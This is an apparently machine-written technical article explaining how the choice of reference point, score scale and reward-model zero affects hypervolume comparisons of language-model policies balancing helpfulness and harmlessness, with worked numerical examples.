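# How the reference point in hypervolume metrics affects comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness

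## Comparing policies on two objectives and measuring hypervolume

Hypervolume summarizes in a single number the quality of a set of options scored on several objectives. Researchers who train language models use it to compare methods that trade off helpfulness (giving a full and useful answer) against harmlessness (avoiding unsafe or unethical content). The number depends on the options' scores and on a reference point, a poor outcome that the evaluator chooses from which to start measuring.

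Comparing two models requires such a number when each is better on a different objective. *EvoPref* (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for language model policies. A policy here is a trained model, or one setting of it, that yields one score on each objective. Some policies scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness. Others scored above 0.95 on harmlessness but only 0.72 on helpfulness. Neither kind is better on both objectives, and a company building a coding assistant could reasonably choose differently from one building a homework helper for children.

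The runs in *EvoPref* ended with 187 policies each on average, so comparing that method with a rival means comparing two large collections. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons for reducing a collection to a number. The number can measure how much better one collection is than another, and when neither is better outright, it can still show some respect in which one is ahead. The paper adds that the reduction always loses information and relies on assumptions about what the user prefers.

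### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some policies can be ranked without combining their scores into one number. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With helpfulness written first, harmlessness second and higher scores better, a policy at (0.6, 0.5) dominates one at (0.5, 0.5), so someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick the second. If two policies are at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2), neither dominates the other. Similarly, a set of policies A dominates a set B if, for every policy in B, A contains one at least as good on both objectives, but the reverse is not true.

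The Pareto front consists of the outcomes that no available outcome dominates. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that the space of possible policies is infinite, so nobody can search all of it. A study therefore plots the front among only the policies it trained.

For example, three policies might score (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2) on helpfulness and harmlessness. None dominates another, so all three lie on the front. The first and last are the extreme policies, because each has the best score on one objective. The nadir point combines the worst value that each objective takes on the front. That value is 0.2 for both objectives, so the nadir point is (0.2, 0.2), although no policy has those scores.

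### How a sweep of weights produces a family of policies

The scores usually come from reward models, each of which rates responses on one objective in place of human judges. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) used two small reward models built on GPT-2, one trained on the helpfulness part of a public dataset of human preferences and the other on the harmlessness part. In practice, those two models define the objectives. When the researchers rescored the same responses with reward models that no method had trained against, their own method stayed ahead, but one rival's performance collapsed, apparently because it had fitted the original reward models.

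To serve different preferences, developers use weights that set how much each objective counts. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, training maximises 0.8 times the harmlessness reward plus 0.2 times the helpfulness reward. Lee and colleagues evaluated each method at eleven settings, from all the weight on helpfulness (0.0, 1.0) to all the weight on harmlessness (1.0, 0.0), in steps of 0.1. The older approach trains a separate policy for each setting, which took about 102 GPU hours in their comparison. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model that receives the weights in its prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), which took about 9 GPU hours.

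The model's answers change as weight shifts from helpfulness to harmlessness. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the MAESTRO model with all the weight on helpfulness listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

Each setting yields one pair of average scores, so the sweep produces eleven points, some of which may not lie on the front. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that many settings did worse than others on both objectives, because the two reward models' scores were almost independent, which left little to trade off.

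Weighted sums also miss some good policies, whatever the weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line across the plot until it last touches the front, and a straight line cannot reach into a dent in the front. The policy at (0.5, 0.5) sits in such a dent. At equal weights it scores 0.5, while both extreme policies score 0.55. At any other weights, one of the extremes is further ahead.

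### Adding up the rectangles

Put the reference point at (0, 0). The outcomes that a policy matches or beats, down to the reference point, fill a rectangle with one corner at (0, 0) and the opposite corner at the policy's scores. The hypervolume of a set is the total area that its rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it for any number of objectives. In the notation used here, with higher scores better:

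The hypervolume HV(A; r) of a set of points A, measured from a reference point r, is the volume of the union of the boxes [r, a] for every a in A that is at least as good as r on every objective.

For the three policies, the separate rectangles have areas of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.18. Their sum, 0.61, is too large because they overlap. The remedy is to cut the covered region into strips along the helpfulness axis:

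| Helpfulness range | Best harmlessness available there | Area of the strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |

The hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.41.

To compute the hypervolume for two objectives, we sort the policies on the front by helpfulness, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, so that their harmlessness scores y₁, y₂, …, yₙ fall. If the reference point is (r₁, r₂) and x₀ = r₁, the hypervolume is the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)(yᵢ − r₂) over all the policies. Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009), in *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, give the mirror image of this formula, for objectives where lower is better. Much of the older literature follows that convention, so its reference points lie above and to the right of the front. The software library moocore handles both conventions. In its documentation, the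 points (5, 5), (4, 6), (2, 7) and (7, 4) have a hypervolume of 39 with a reference point of (0, 0) if higher is better, and 38 with a reference point of (10, 10) if lower is better.

A policy's hypervolume contribution is the area that the set loses when that policy is removed. Removing (0.5, 0.5) reduces the area from 0.41 to 0.32, so its contribution is 0.09. Each extreme policy contributes 0.08. The policy at (0.5, 0.5) therefore contributes the most, even though it is the only policy in the set that no choice of weights would select. A dominated policy, such as one at (0.4, 0.4), contributes nothing because its rectangle lies inside that of (0.5, 0.5).

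### Origin, and agreement with dominance

Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced hypervolume in 1998 to compare evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a population of candidate solutions through selection and random variation. In *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Zitzler and Thiele (1999) described it as the "size of the space covered" and applied it to a packing problem with two to four knapsacks, where the profit in each knapsack was one objective. They liked that it scores each algorithm independently of the others, but suspected that it might overrate some solutions because it could favour fronts that bulge outwards over fronts with dents.

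Zitzler and Thiele measured their rectangles from zero, which makes sense for profits because an empty knapsack earns nothing. Reward model scores have no such minimum. Lee and colleagues report average scores below zero for some methods, and zero has no special meaning on that scale. Anyone computing hypervolume from these scores therefore has to choose a reference point.

According to *HypE* (Bader and Zitzler, 2011), few researchers used hypervolume before 2003, perhaps because it was awkward to program and slow to compute. Several theoretical papers then showed that it was the only known measure that always gives a set a higher value than any set it dominates. By 2007 almost a quarter of the papers at a leading conference on evolutionary multi-objective optimisation used or studied it.

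To see why the property holds, suppose set A dominates set B. Any outcome in B's rectangles is no better than some policy in B, and A has a policy at least as good as that one, so A's rectangles cover the outcome too. A's area is therefore at least as large as B's. It is strictly larger because A also has a policy that nothing in B matches on both objectives, so A covers a small patch just below and to the left of that policy that B does not. In the example, improving the middle policy from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) raises the hypervolume from 0.41 to 0.44.

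A set with a larger hypervolume is not necessarily better. The larger value rules out that the other set is better, but the two may be incomparable, each with policies that the other cannot match. Zitzler and colleagues proved that no finite list of numbers, each computed from one set alone, can settle in general whether one set is better than another. When neither set dominates, hypervolume still ranks them, and the ranking depends on the assumptions built into the measure, including the reference point.

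### Where the reference point may stand

The proof requires the reference point to be worse than the policies being compared. Lu and colleagues include a version of this condition in their definition, where the reference point may not exceed any policy's score on any objective. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that every point on the true Pareto front should dominate the reference point, so that the true front gets the highest possible value. This is demanding for language models because nobody knows their true front. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2018) report in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation* that researchers usually pick a point slightly worse than the nadir point, so that every policy on the front contributes some area.

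If the reference point is exactly at the nadir point, (0.2, 0.2), each extreme policy ties with it on one objective and contributes no area. The hypervolume is 0.09, all of it from the middle policy. If a developer then improves (0.9, 0.2) to (0.95, 0.2), the new set dominates the old one, but the hypervolume stays the same. Similarly, the result on hypervolume growth in *Worst-case complexity analysis of derivative-free methods for multi-objective optimization* (2025) requires a reference point some distance beyond the worst values. The expected increase can fail to appear if the reference point is exactly at those values.

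A policy that falls below the reference point on even one objective adds nothing to the hypervolume. With the reference point at (0.3, 0), the policy at (0.2, 0.9) is excluded, although it is the most harmless of the three, and the other two cover 0.18. Guerreiro and colleagues' definition excludes such policies, as does the R function documented under *Hypervolume metric*. Other software does not check for them. The documentation of DeepHyper, a Python library, warns that the computation will "quietly fail" if any point is worse than the reference point. In this example, the strip formula without such a check gives the first strip a negative width and returns a plausible 0.14 instead of 0.18.

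### One policy, a family, or a training signal

The hypervolume of a single policy is the area of a rectangle whose sides are the policy's margins over the reference point in helpfulness and harmlessness. If the bounds reported in *EvoPref* are treated as exact scores and the reference point is (0, 0), the more helpful kind of policy has a hypervolume of 0.85 × 0.76 = 0.646 and the more harmless kind has 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684. The more harmless kind scores higher here, although neither is better on both objectives, and a different reference point can reverse the order.

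Alignment studies more often score a whole family of policies. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, Lee and colleagues report a hypervolume of 10.59 for MAESTRO's eleven settings and 9.48 for the runner-up, averaged over five repetitions. These values are far above 0.41 only because the reward models use wider scales. Rescaling an objective and the reference point together multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor. Rankings within one study therefore stay the same, but values from different studies are not comparable. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) also varies the weights, from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and reports hypervolume as one of its measures. *APEX* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, instead computes hypervolume over ten checkpoints saved at regular intervals during one training run.

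A family's score doesn't depend on which weights produced which policy. Suppose a model answers a request for maximum harmlessness with its most helpful policy, and a request for maximum helpfulness with its most harmless one. The plot would still have the same three points, and the hypervolume would still be 0.41. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object more generally that a model can score well on hypervolume while ignoring the user's stated preference, so they propose a separate measure of whether its behaviour follows the weights.

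Hypervolume can also guide training. After each training step, Lu and colleagues test the new checkpoint on validation problems and compute ΔHV, the hypervolume it would add to that of the best checkpoints so far. They then multiply the rewards in the next step by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV), which ranges from 0.5 when the checkpoint adds nothing to nearly 2 when it adds a great deal. Their objectives were accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems. For each of three training algorithms, at least one choice of weights beat the fixed-reward baseline on all three objectives. With one algorithm, however, equal weights produced the highest multipliers but weaker results than the other two settings, which Lu and colleagues attribute to overly aggressive updates. A checkpoint at either end of the front adds hypervolume that extends to the reference point, so the choice of reference point affects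 the rewards and therefore the trained model.

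## When moving the reference point reverses a ranking

### One policy and its exchange rate

A single policy with helpfulness h and harmlessness s has hypervolume (h − r₁)(s − r₂), where (r₁, r₂) is the reference point. For example, policy P at (0.9, 0.5) and policy Q at (0.7, 0.7) do not dominate each other. With the reference point at the origin, Q ranks higher, since P scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Q scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Lowering the harmlessness reference to −0.5 while keeping the helpfulness reference at zero reverses the ranking, with P scoring 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 and Q scoring 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. The policies tie at 0.63 when the harmlessness reference is −0.2, and P ranks higher at any lower value.

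A more lenient baseline for harmlessness favours the less harmless policy because hypervolume multiplies the two margins, so the ranking depends on proportional changes. With the reference point at the origin, switching from P to Q raises the harmlessness margin by 40% and cuts the helpfulness margin by 22%. With the harmlessness baseline at −0.5, the same gain of 0.2 raises the harmlessness margin by only 20%, which no longer makes up for the loss in helpfulness.

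For small changes, gaining one point of helpfulness and losing (s − r₂)/(h − r₁) points of harmlessness leaves the product unchanged. This exchange rate depends on the reference point. At Q, it is 1 when the reference point is the origin and 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7, when the reference point is (0, −0.5). Raising the helpfulness reference has a similar effect. With a reference point of (0.3, 0), the rate at Q is 1.75, and P scores higher than Q, 0.30 to 0.28.

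The ranking of the two kinds of policy from *EvoPref* also reverses. The more harmless kind has the larger hypervolume when the reference point is at the origin. The two tie at 0.494 when the helpfulness reference is 0.2, and the more helpful kind has the larger hypervolume when it is above 0.2.

Miranda and Von Zuben (2016), in *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks*, treated the loss on each training example as a separate objective, gave all of them the same reference value μ, and trained one network to maximise the logarithm of the hypervolume. Each example is then weighted in proportion to 1/(μ − loss), so examples with larger losses count more. As μ approaches the largest loss, only the example with that loss matters, and as μ moves far away, the weights even out and training approaches ordinary minimisation of the average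 loss. In their test on images of handwritten digits, hypervolume training cut the classification error by 20%. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a reference point just below a policy's scores puts most of the weight on the objective with the smaller margin over that point, while moving the point far away by equal amounts on both objectives gives something close to the plain sum of the two scores.

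The direction in which the reference point recedes also matters. *On the relation between Nash bargaining solution and the weighting method* (2003) considers a baseline at −α times a fixed positive vector and lets α grow without limit. The option with the largest product then tends to the one with the largest weighted sum, with weights equal to the reciprocals of the vector's components. A baseline that recedes along (−α, −2α) therefore gives helpfulness twice the weight of harmlessness in the limit, and P wins with a weighted sum of 2.3 to Q's 2.1. Along (−2α, −α), the weights swap and Q wins, 2.1 to 1.9.

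A developer could use this effect deliberately. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Self-Adjusting Weighted Gradient in Machine Learning Tasks* (2015) interprets the reference values as "prior inverse importances" of the objectives, and argues that they reflect a user's intent better than the weights in a weighted sum. That interpretation is reasonable when somebody chose the reference point to express a preference, but less reassuring when the point is a software default, which then implies a preference that nobody stated.

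### The same product in bargaining theory

The formula for a single policy is the same as the one maximised in the Nash bargaining solution, with r in place of the disagreement point. John Nash proposed the solution in 1950 as an answer to how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines it as the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they will receive if talks fail.

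The reversal above makes sense in bargaining. Suppose two negotiators are choosing between P and Q, and one cares only about helpfulness while the other cares only about harmlessness. If failure to agree leaves both at zero, the product favours Q. If failure would leave harmlessness at −0.5, the harmlessness negotiator has more to lose and is in a weaker position, so the product favours P.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the assumptions that single out Nash's solution: Pareto optimality, symmetry between the players, independence of scale, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last means that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the choice. The paper also notes that authors commonly normalise payoffs so that the disagreement point is zero. The Nash product then simplifies to u₁u₂, and the disagreement point no longer appears in the formula,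 although it still determines the answer.

The identity is purely arithmetic and gives no reason to choose any particular r. A disagreement point describes what would happen if bargaining failed, and researchers who use the bargaining product for optimisation have to find an equivalent. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets the objectives compete until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can improve by changing only its own part, and takes the losses at that point as the disagreement levels. A second phase then maximises the product of the improvements over them. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) uses a different bargaining rule that also depends strongly on the disagreement point. For that point, it considers an equilibrium, the worst scores among the designs that are each best on one objective, and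 a limit of acceptance that each player states before bargaining begins. The counterpart of a stated limit here is the lowest helpfulness and the lowest harmlessness that a developer would ship.

### The gap between two families

If an evaluator lowers the reference point by d₁ on helpfulness and d₂ on harmlessness, the region that a family of policies covers gains a strip along its left side and another along the bottom.

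The left strip has width d₁. It reaches up to the family's best harmlessness score, Y, because the most harmless policy matches or beats every outcome in the strip. The bottom strip has height d₂ and stretches right to the family's best helpfulness score, X. Together with the small corner where they meet, they add

d₁(Y − r₂) + d₂(X − r₁) + d₁d₂.

For a second family, only X and Y are different. Subtracting one increase from the other removes everything else, so the gap between families A and B changes by

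d₁(Y_A − Y_B) + d₂(X_A − X_B).

The subscripts on X and Y name the family. Moving the helpfulness reference changes the hypervolume gap in proportion to the difference in best harmlessness, and moving the harmlessness reference changes it in proportion to the difference in best helpfulness. The change is linear in r and depends only on the extreme policies. The policies between them affect the size of the gap at the starting point but not how it changes.

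The strip formula from Auger and colleagues gives the same result. When higher scores are better, it expands to K − r₁Y − r₂X + r₁r₂, where K is the formula's value at the origin. A family's hypervolume from one reference point and its best score on each objective are therefore enough to calculate its hypervolume from any other point, provided no policy falls below either reference point. Once a rising reference point passes an extreme policy, that policy drops out, another becomes the extreme, and the formula needs new values of X and Y.

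*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two sets on objectives where lower is better. The first contains only the end points (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the second contains four points between them: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the second set has the larger hypervolume, 19 to 11. At (11, 11), the first set has the larger hypervolume, 96 to 94. The first set's best score on each objective is better by 1, and the reference point moved by 5 on each axis, so the first set's hypervolume minus the second's should rise by 5 + 5 = 10. This matches the actual change, from −8 to +2, and the sets tie at (10, 10).

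A ranking can reverse without the reference point moving farther away on both axes. In *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017), set P beats set Q by 44 to 40 when the reference point is (11, 9), but loses by 48 to 49 when it is (10, 11). The first coordinate moves 1 closer and the second moves 2 farther away, so neither point is the more cautious choice.

Let family A be the three policies from earlier, (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2), and let family B be (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6), where all the numbers are reward model scores. Family A has a very helpful policy, a very harmless one and a mediocre compromise, while family B has two good compromises and no specialists. A's best score on each objective is 0.9 and B's is 0.7, so lowering the reference point on either axis shifts the hypervolume gap in A's favour by a fifth of the amount lowered.

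| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.13, 0.13) | 0.193 | 0.315 | B |
| (0, 0) | 0.410 | 0.480 | B |
| (−0.175, −0.175) | 0.756 | 0.756 | tie |
| (−0.42, −0.42) | 1.342 | 1.244 | A |

A's lead keeps growing as the reference point moves further below the tie. If the reference point moves down equally on both axes, the family with the larger sum of best helpfulness and best harmlessness scores eventually wins, regardless of the scores between those extremes. Here that is A, with 1.8 against 1.4. A developer who wants one balanced assistant would probably still choose B, even though A has the larger hypervolume.

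### A weak third method can change the winner

The table's first and last reference points both follow a rule from *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which warns that hypervolume can be highly sensitive to the reference point. For objectives where higher is better, the rule sets each coordinate to the minimum score minus a tenth of the range. Scores across A and B run from 0.2 to 0.9 on both objectives, a range of 0.7, so the reference point is 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13 on each axis. With that point, B has the larger hypervolume, 0.315 to A's 0.193.

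Suppose we add a poor method C to the comparison, with policies at (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3). Every policy in B dominates both of C's policies, as does A's middle policy. If the rule takes its minimum over all observed scores, adding C lowers the minimum to −0.3 and widens the range to 1.2, so the reference point drops to −0.42 on each axis. A now beats B by 1.342 to 1.244, although no score in A or B has changed. C comes last with 0.158.

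In bargaining terms, C is an irrelevant alternative. It affects the order of A and B here because the rule computes r from every family's scores. If r were fixed, C could not affect that order, since each family's hypervolume depends only on its own scores and on r.

*On Scalability* avoids this particular problem because it takes the minimum and the range over only the non-dominated policies. None of C's policies are non-dominated, so r would stay at 0.13 and B would stay ahead. But a different method in place of C could still reverse the ranking. It could produce one policy at (−0.3, 0.95), which refuses nearly everything, and another at (0.95, −0.3), which refuses almost nothing. Both would be non-dominated, since each would have the best score on one objective. The rule would then put r at −0.425 on both axes, and A would beat B by 1.356 to 1.256.

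Setting the reference point from all observed scores is common enough to matter. *How to Evaluate Solutions* reviewed 48 uses of hypervolume in software engineering studies. Ten used the worst values among the solutions found as the reference point, nine used the nadir point and six used a boundary of the problem. The reviewers could not tell what the other 23 used. Some alignment studies also use the observed minimum.

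### When the order is safe

If one family dominates another, no permissible reference point can put the dominated family ahead. This is consistent with the gap formula, because the dominating family's best scores are at least as good on both objectives, so lowering the reference point can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. More generally, a family that is ahead at one reference point stays ahead at every lower one if its best scores are at least as good as its rival's on both objectives. Lowering the reference point can therefore reverse a ranking only if the leader's best score is worse than its rival's on at least one objective.

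Moving the reference point also can't reverse the ranking of two families with the same best scores, even when neither dominates, as long as the point stays below all the policies. If A's middle policy is replaced with one at (0.4, 0.7), the new family beats the original by 0.42 to 0.41 from the origin, and by the same 0.01 from every other such reference point. The ranking of P and Q holds for a more limited set of moves. P's lead of 0.2 in helpfulness equals Q's lead in harmlessness, so lowering both coordinates of the reference point by the same amount, however large, leaves Q ahead by 0.04.

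These results apply to two objectives. With three, lowering one coordinate of the reference point adds a slab to each family's hypervolume, and the base of that slab is the family's hypervolume on the other two objectives. The size of the base depends partly on policies in the middle of the front, so the best scores alone no longer determine how the gap between families changes.

Like rescaling, adding a constant to every harmlessness score and to r₂ preserves the order, because it leaves every margin unchanged. Guerreiro and colleagues call hypervolume scaling independent, but the order is only guaranteed if the reference point is rescaled with the scores. With the reference point at (0, −0.5), P led Q by 0.90 to 0.84. If the harmlessness scores are converted to percentages but the harmlessness reference stays at −0.5, that reference is equivalent to −0.005 on the old scale, and Q leads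 by 49.35 to 45.45.

Some rules of thumb contain this mistake. Auger and colleagues record two rules in their survey of common practice: a box 1% larger than the space of objective values, and a box that extends past the most extreme values by 1. Only the 1% margin scales with the data. With scores between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from the minimum puts the reference point for A and B at (−0.8, −0.8), and A wins by 2.49 to 2.24. With the same scores as percentages, the rule gives (19, 19), and B wins by 2,501 to 1,041.

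### Stretching the scale

Shifting scores or multiplying them by a positive constant preserves the relative sizes of their differences. Other changes of scale can alter those relative sizes and so reverse a ranking, even when the reference point goes through the same conversion.

Suppose that the scores for P and Q are probabilities, such as the chance that a judge finds a response acceptable. From a reference of 0.1 on both objectives, P has a hypervolume of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and Q has 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Now convert everything to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is also a common way to express a probability:

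| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, both objectives | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| P's helpfulness | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| P's harmlessness | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q's score on both objectives | 0.7 | 0.85 |

On the new scale P has a hypervolume of 9.66 and Q has 9.27, so P is ahead. The conversion kept the order of the scores on each objective, and so all the dominance relations, but it changed the spacing between scores. As probabilities, P's lead in helpfulness and Q's lead in harmlessness are both 0.2. As log-odds, P's lead is 1.35 and Q's is 0.85, because the scale stretches as a probability approaches 1.

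In *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022) plot a similar reversal between two sets of points. They observe that hypervolume treats linear changes in different objectives as equivalent, which may not match the decision maker's view. Their own search method picks points by how much information they would provide, a criterion that stays the same under any order-preserving change of scale. The performance of every algorithm they tested changed across several scales, although theirs tended to remain among the strongest. Such conversions are common practice, and in one of their benchmarks, a chemical reaction, they take logarithms of the yield and the environmental impact before computing anything.

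So a reference point doesn't fully specify the comparison unless the scale of the scores is also given. A reference point of 0.1 means something different for probabilities than for log-odds, and moving r cannot in general make the ranking on one scale match the ranking on the other.

### Reward models have no natural zero

Reward model scores have no fixed point comparable to 0% on a percentage scale, because the usual way of training these models leaves the position of zero undetermined.

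Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a judge preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the judge prefers a response with reward a to one with reward b with probability σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 give σ(1), about 73%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the training loss by multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices and taking the negative logarithm. This gives a sum with one term, −log σ(a − b), for each pair, where a is the reward of the preferred response.

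As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, only the difference a − b between two rewards matters, and a single reward has no meaning as a probability. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 predict a 73% preference and produce the same loss as any other pair with a difference of 1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states more precisely that if a score that reproduces the preferences exists, it is unique up to an additive constant. (None exists if the log-odds of the preferences fail to cancel around some loop of comparisons.) Each comparison stays within one prompt, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect comparisons between policies that answer the same test prompts, because their averages all shift by the same amount. If two studies use different prompts, their averages may have shifted by different amounts.

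A reference point of (0, 0) is arbitrary on these scales, even though it looks neutral. If the harmlessness reward model is retrained so that it scores every response 0.3 higher, it still predicts the same preferences, but P moves to (0.9, 0.8) and Q to (0.7, 1.0). Measured from (0, 0), P now beats Q by 0.72 to 0.70, whereas Q won before. Adding 0.2 to both objectives also reverses the ranking of the two families, so that A beats B by 0.81 to 0.80.

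Developers can set the zero by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all the items to sum to zero, because the data cannot determine the scores without a constraint of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mentions subtracting a running mean from the rewards. Either way, zero is the average of whatever was scored, so adding a batch of poor responses moves it. An average is also a bad reference point because it excludes every policy that is below average on either objective. Elo ratings, which also come from paired comparisons, have a zero set by convention too.

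Computing r from the observed scores solves the problem of the floating zero, because the minimum and the range shift with the scores. But the comparison between two methods then depends on which other methods are included, as it did with C. Setting the reference point at the scores of one named policy, measured on the same prompts, would avoid both problems, but someone would still have to justify the choice of policy.

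The Bradley–Terry model can be written in a form with a fixed zero. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) writes the chance that one competitor beats another as w₁/(w₁ + w₂), where the w's are positive strengths. Multiplying all the strengths by a positive constant leaves these chances unchanged, and a competitor with zero strength would always lose. The rewards are the logarithms of the strengths, so an unknown constant added to the rewards becomes an unknown factor multiplying the strengths. That factor doesn't affect hypervolume rankings when the reference point is zero.

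If each policy's average reward is treated as the logarithm of its strength, a single policy's hypervolume measured from zero strength is e^h × e^s = e^(h+s). This ranks policies by the sum of their rewards, which is 1.4 for both P and Q, so they tie. For the families, A leads B by 4.70 to 4.02 on the strength scale, but B leads A by 0.48 to 0.41 when the evaluator measures rewards from zero. Both scales describe the same preferences, and there is no better reason to measure area on one than on the other.

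## Which sets of policies maximise hypervolume

The comparisons so far took the policies as given. Suppose instead a developer could place a fixed number of policies, μ, anywhere on the Pareto front. A placement that maximises hypervolume is called an optimal μ-distribution. It shows which trade-offs hypervolume favours, and so where a training method that rewards added hypervolume, like that of Lu and colleagues, pushes its policies. The optimal placement depends on the reference point, most of all when μ is small.

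Most papers on this theory use the older convention, in which lower is better. Let x be a policy's loss of helpfulness compared with the most helpful policy on the front, and let y be its loss of harmlessness, or harm for short, compared with the safest policy. The front is a falling curve y = f(x), with the most helpful policy at its left end and the safest at its right end. The reference point (r₁, r₂) lies above and to the right of both. The steepness of the curve, −f′(x), is how much harm a developer avoids per unit of helpfulness given up. In the examples below, both losses run from 0 to 1, so the nadir point is (1, 1).

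### Each policy and its two neighbours

Sort the policies from left to right, x₁ < x₂ < … < x_μ. The area that policy i alone covers is a rectangle. The next policy limits it on the right and the previous policy limits it at the top, so its area is

(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(f(xᵢ₋₁) − f(xᵢ)).

The first policy has no left neighbour, so r₂ replaces f(x₀). The last policy has no right neighbour, so r₁ replaces x_μ₊₁.

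If a developer slides one policy along the front between its neighbours, only this rectangle changes. In an optimal set, each policy must therefore make its own rectangle as large as its neighbours allow. Auger and colleagues set the derivative of the area to zero and obtain a condition for every policy that is not at an end of the front:

−f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₋₁) − f(xᵢ)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ).

In words, the rectangle's height divided by its width equals the steepness of the front at that policy. With a single policy, the right-hand side becomes the exchange rate described earlier, (r₂ − y)/(r₁ − x), so the best single policy is where the front's steepness equals that rate.

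The reference point appears only in the conditions for the first and last policies, but it indirectly affects the positions of the others. Once the first two positions are known, the condition fixes the third, then the fourth, and so on. Auger and colleagues point out that this reduces a search over μ positions to a search over two.

An optimal set exists if the front is continuous, but may not exist if the front has a jump. In *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization* (2012), Auger, Bader and colleagues constructed a front that follows y = 1.2 − x up to and including x = 0.5, and y = 1 − x after that. The best place for a single policy would be (0.5, 0.5), but that point is not on the front. Policies just to the right of the jump can get arbitrarily close to the hypervolume of (0.5, 0.5), but none reaches it.

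### Five policies on a straight front

On a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the steepness is 1 everywhere, so the condition reduces to xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, which means the policies are evenly spaced. The positions of the first and last policies depend on the reference point.

The μ policies that maximise hypervolume can be found by extending the line past both ends. A horizontal line at height r₂ meets the extended line at x = 1 − r₂, and a vertical line at r₁ meets it at x = r₁. The policies divide the interval between these two points into μ + 1 equal parts, as long as they all lie on the real front. With five policies and the reference point at the nadir point, (1, 1), the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the policies are at 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. With (1.1, 1.1), it runs from −0.1 to 1.1 and they are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With (1.25, 1.25), it runs from −0.25 to 1.25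 and they are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Moving the reference point further out on both axes does not change the set, because the outer policies are already at the ends of the front.

Each of these three sets has the largest hypervolume at one of the three reference points:

| Losses of helpfulness | Reference 1.0 | Reference 1.1 | Reference 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 to 5/6 | **0.417** | 0.593 | 0.896 |
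| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.410 | **0.600** | 0.923 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.585 | **0.938** |

All fifteen policies lie on the true front. Moving the reference point from 1.0 to 1.25 fully reverses the ranking of the three sets, which is consistent with the gap formula because the wider sets have better extremes.

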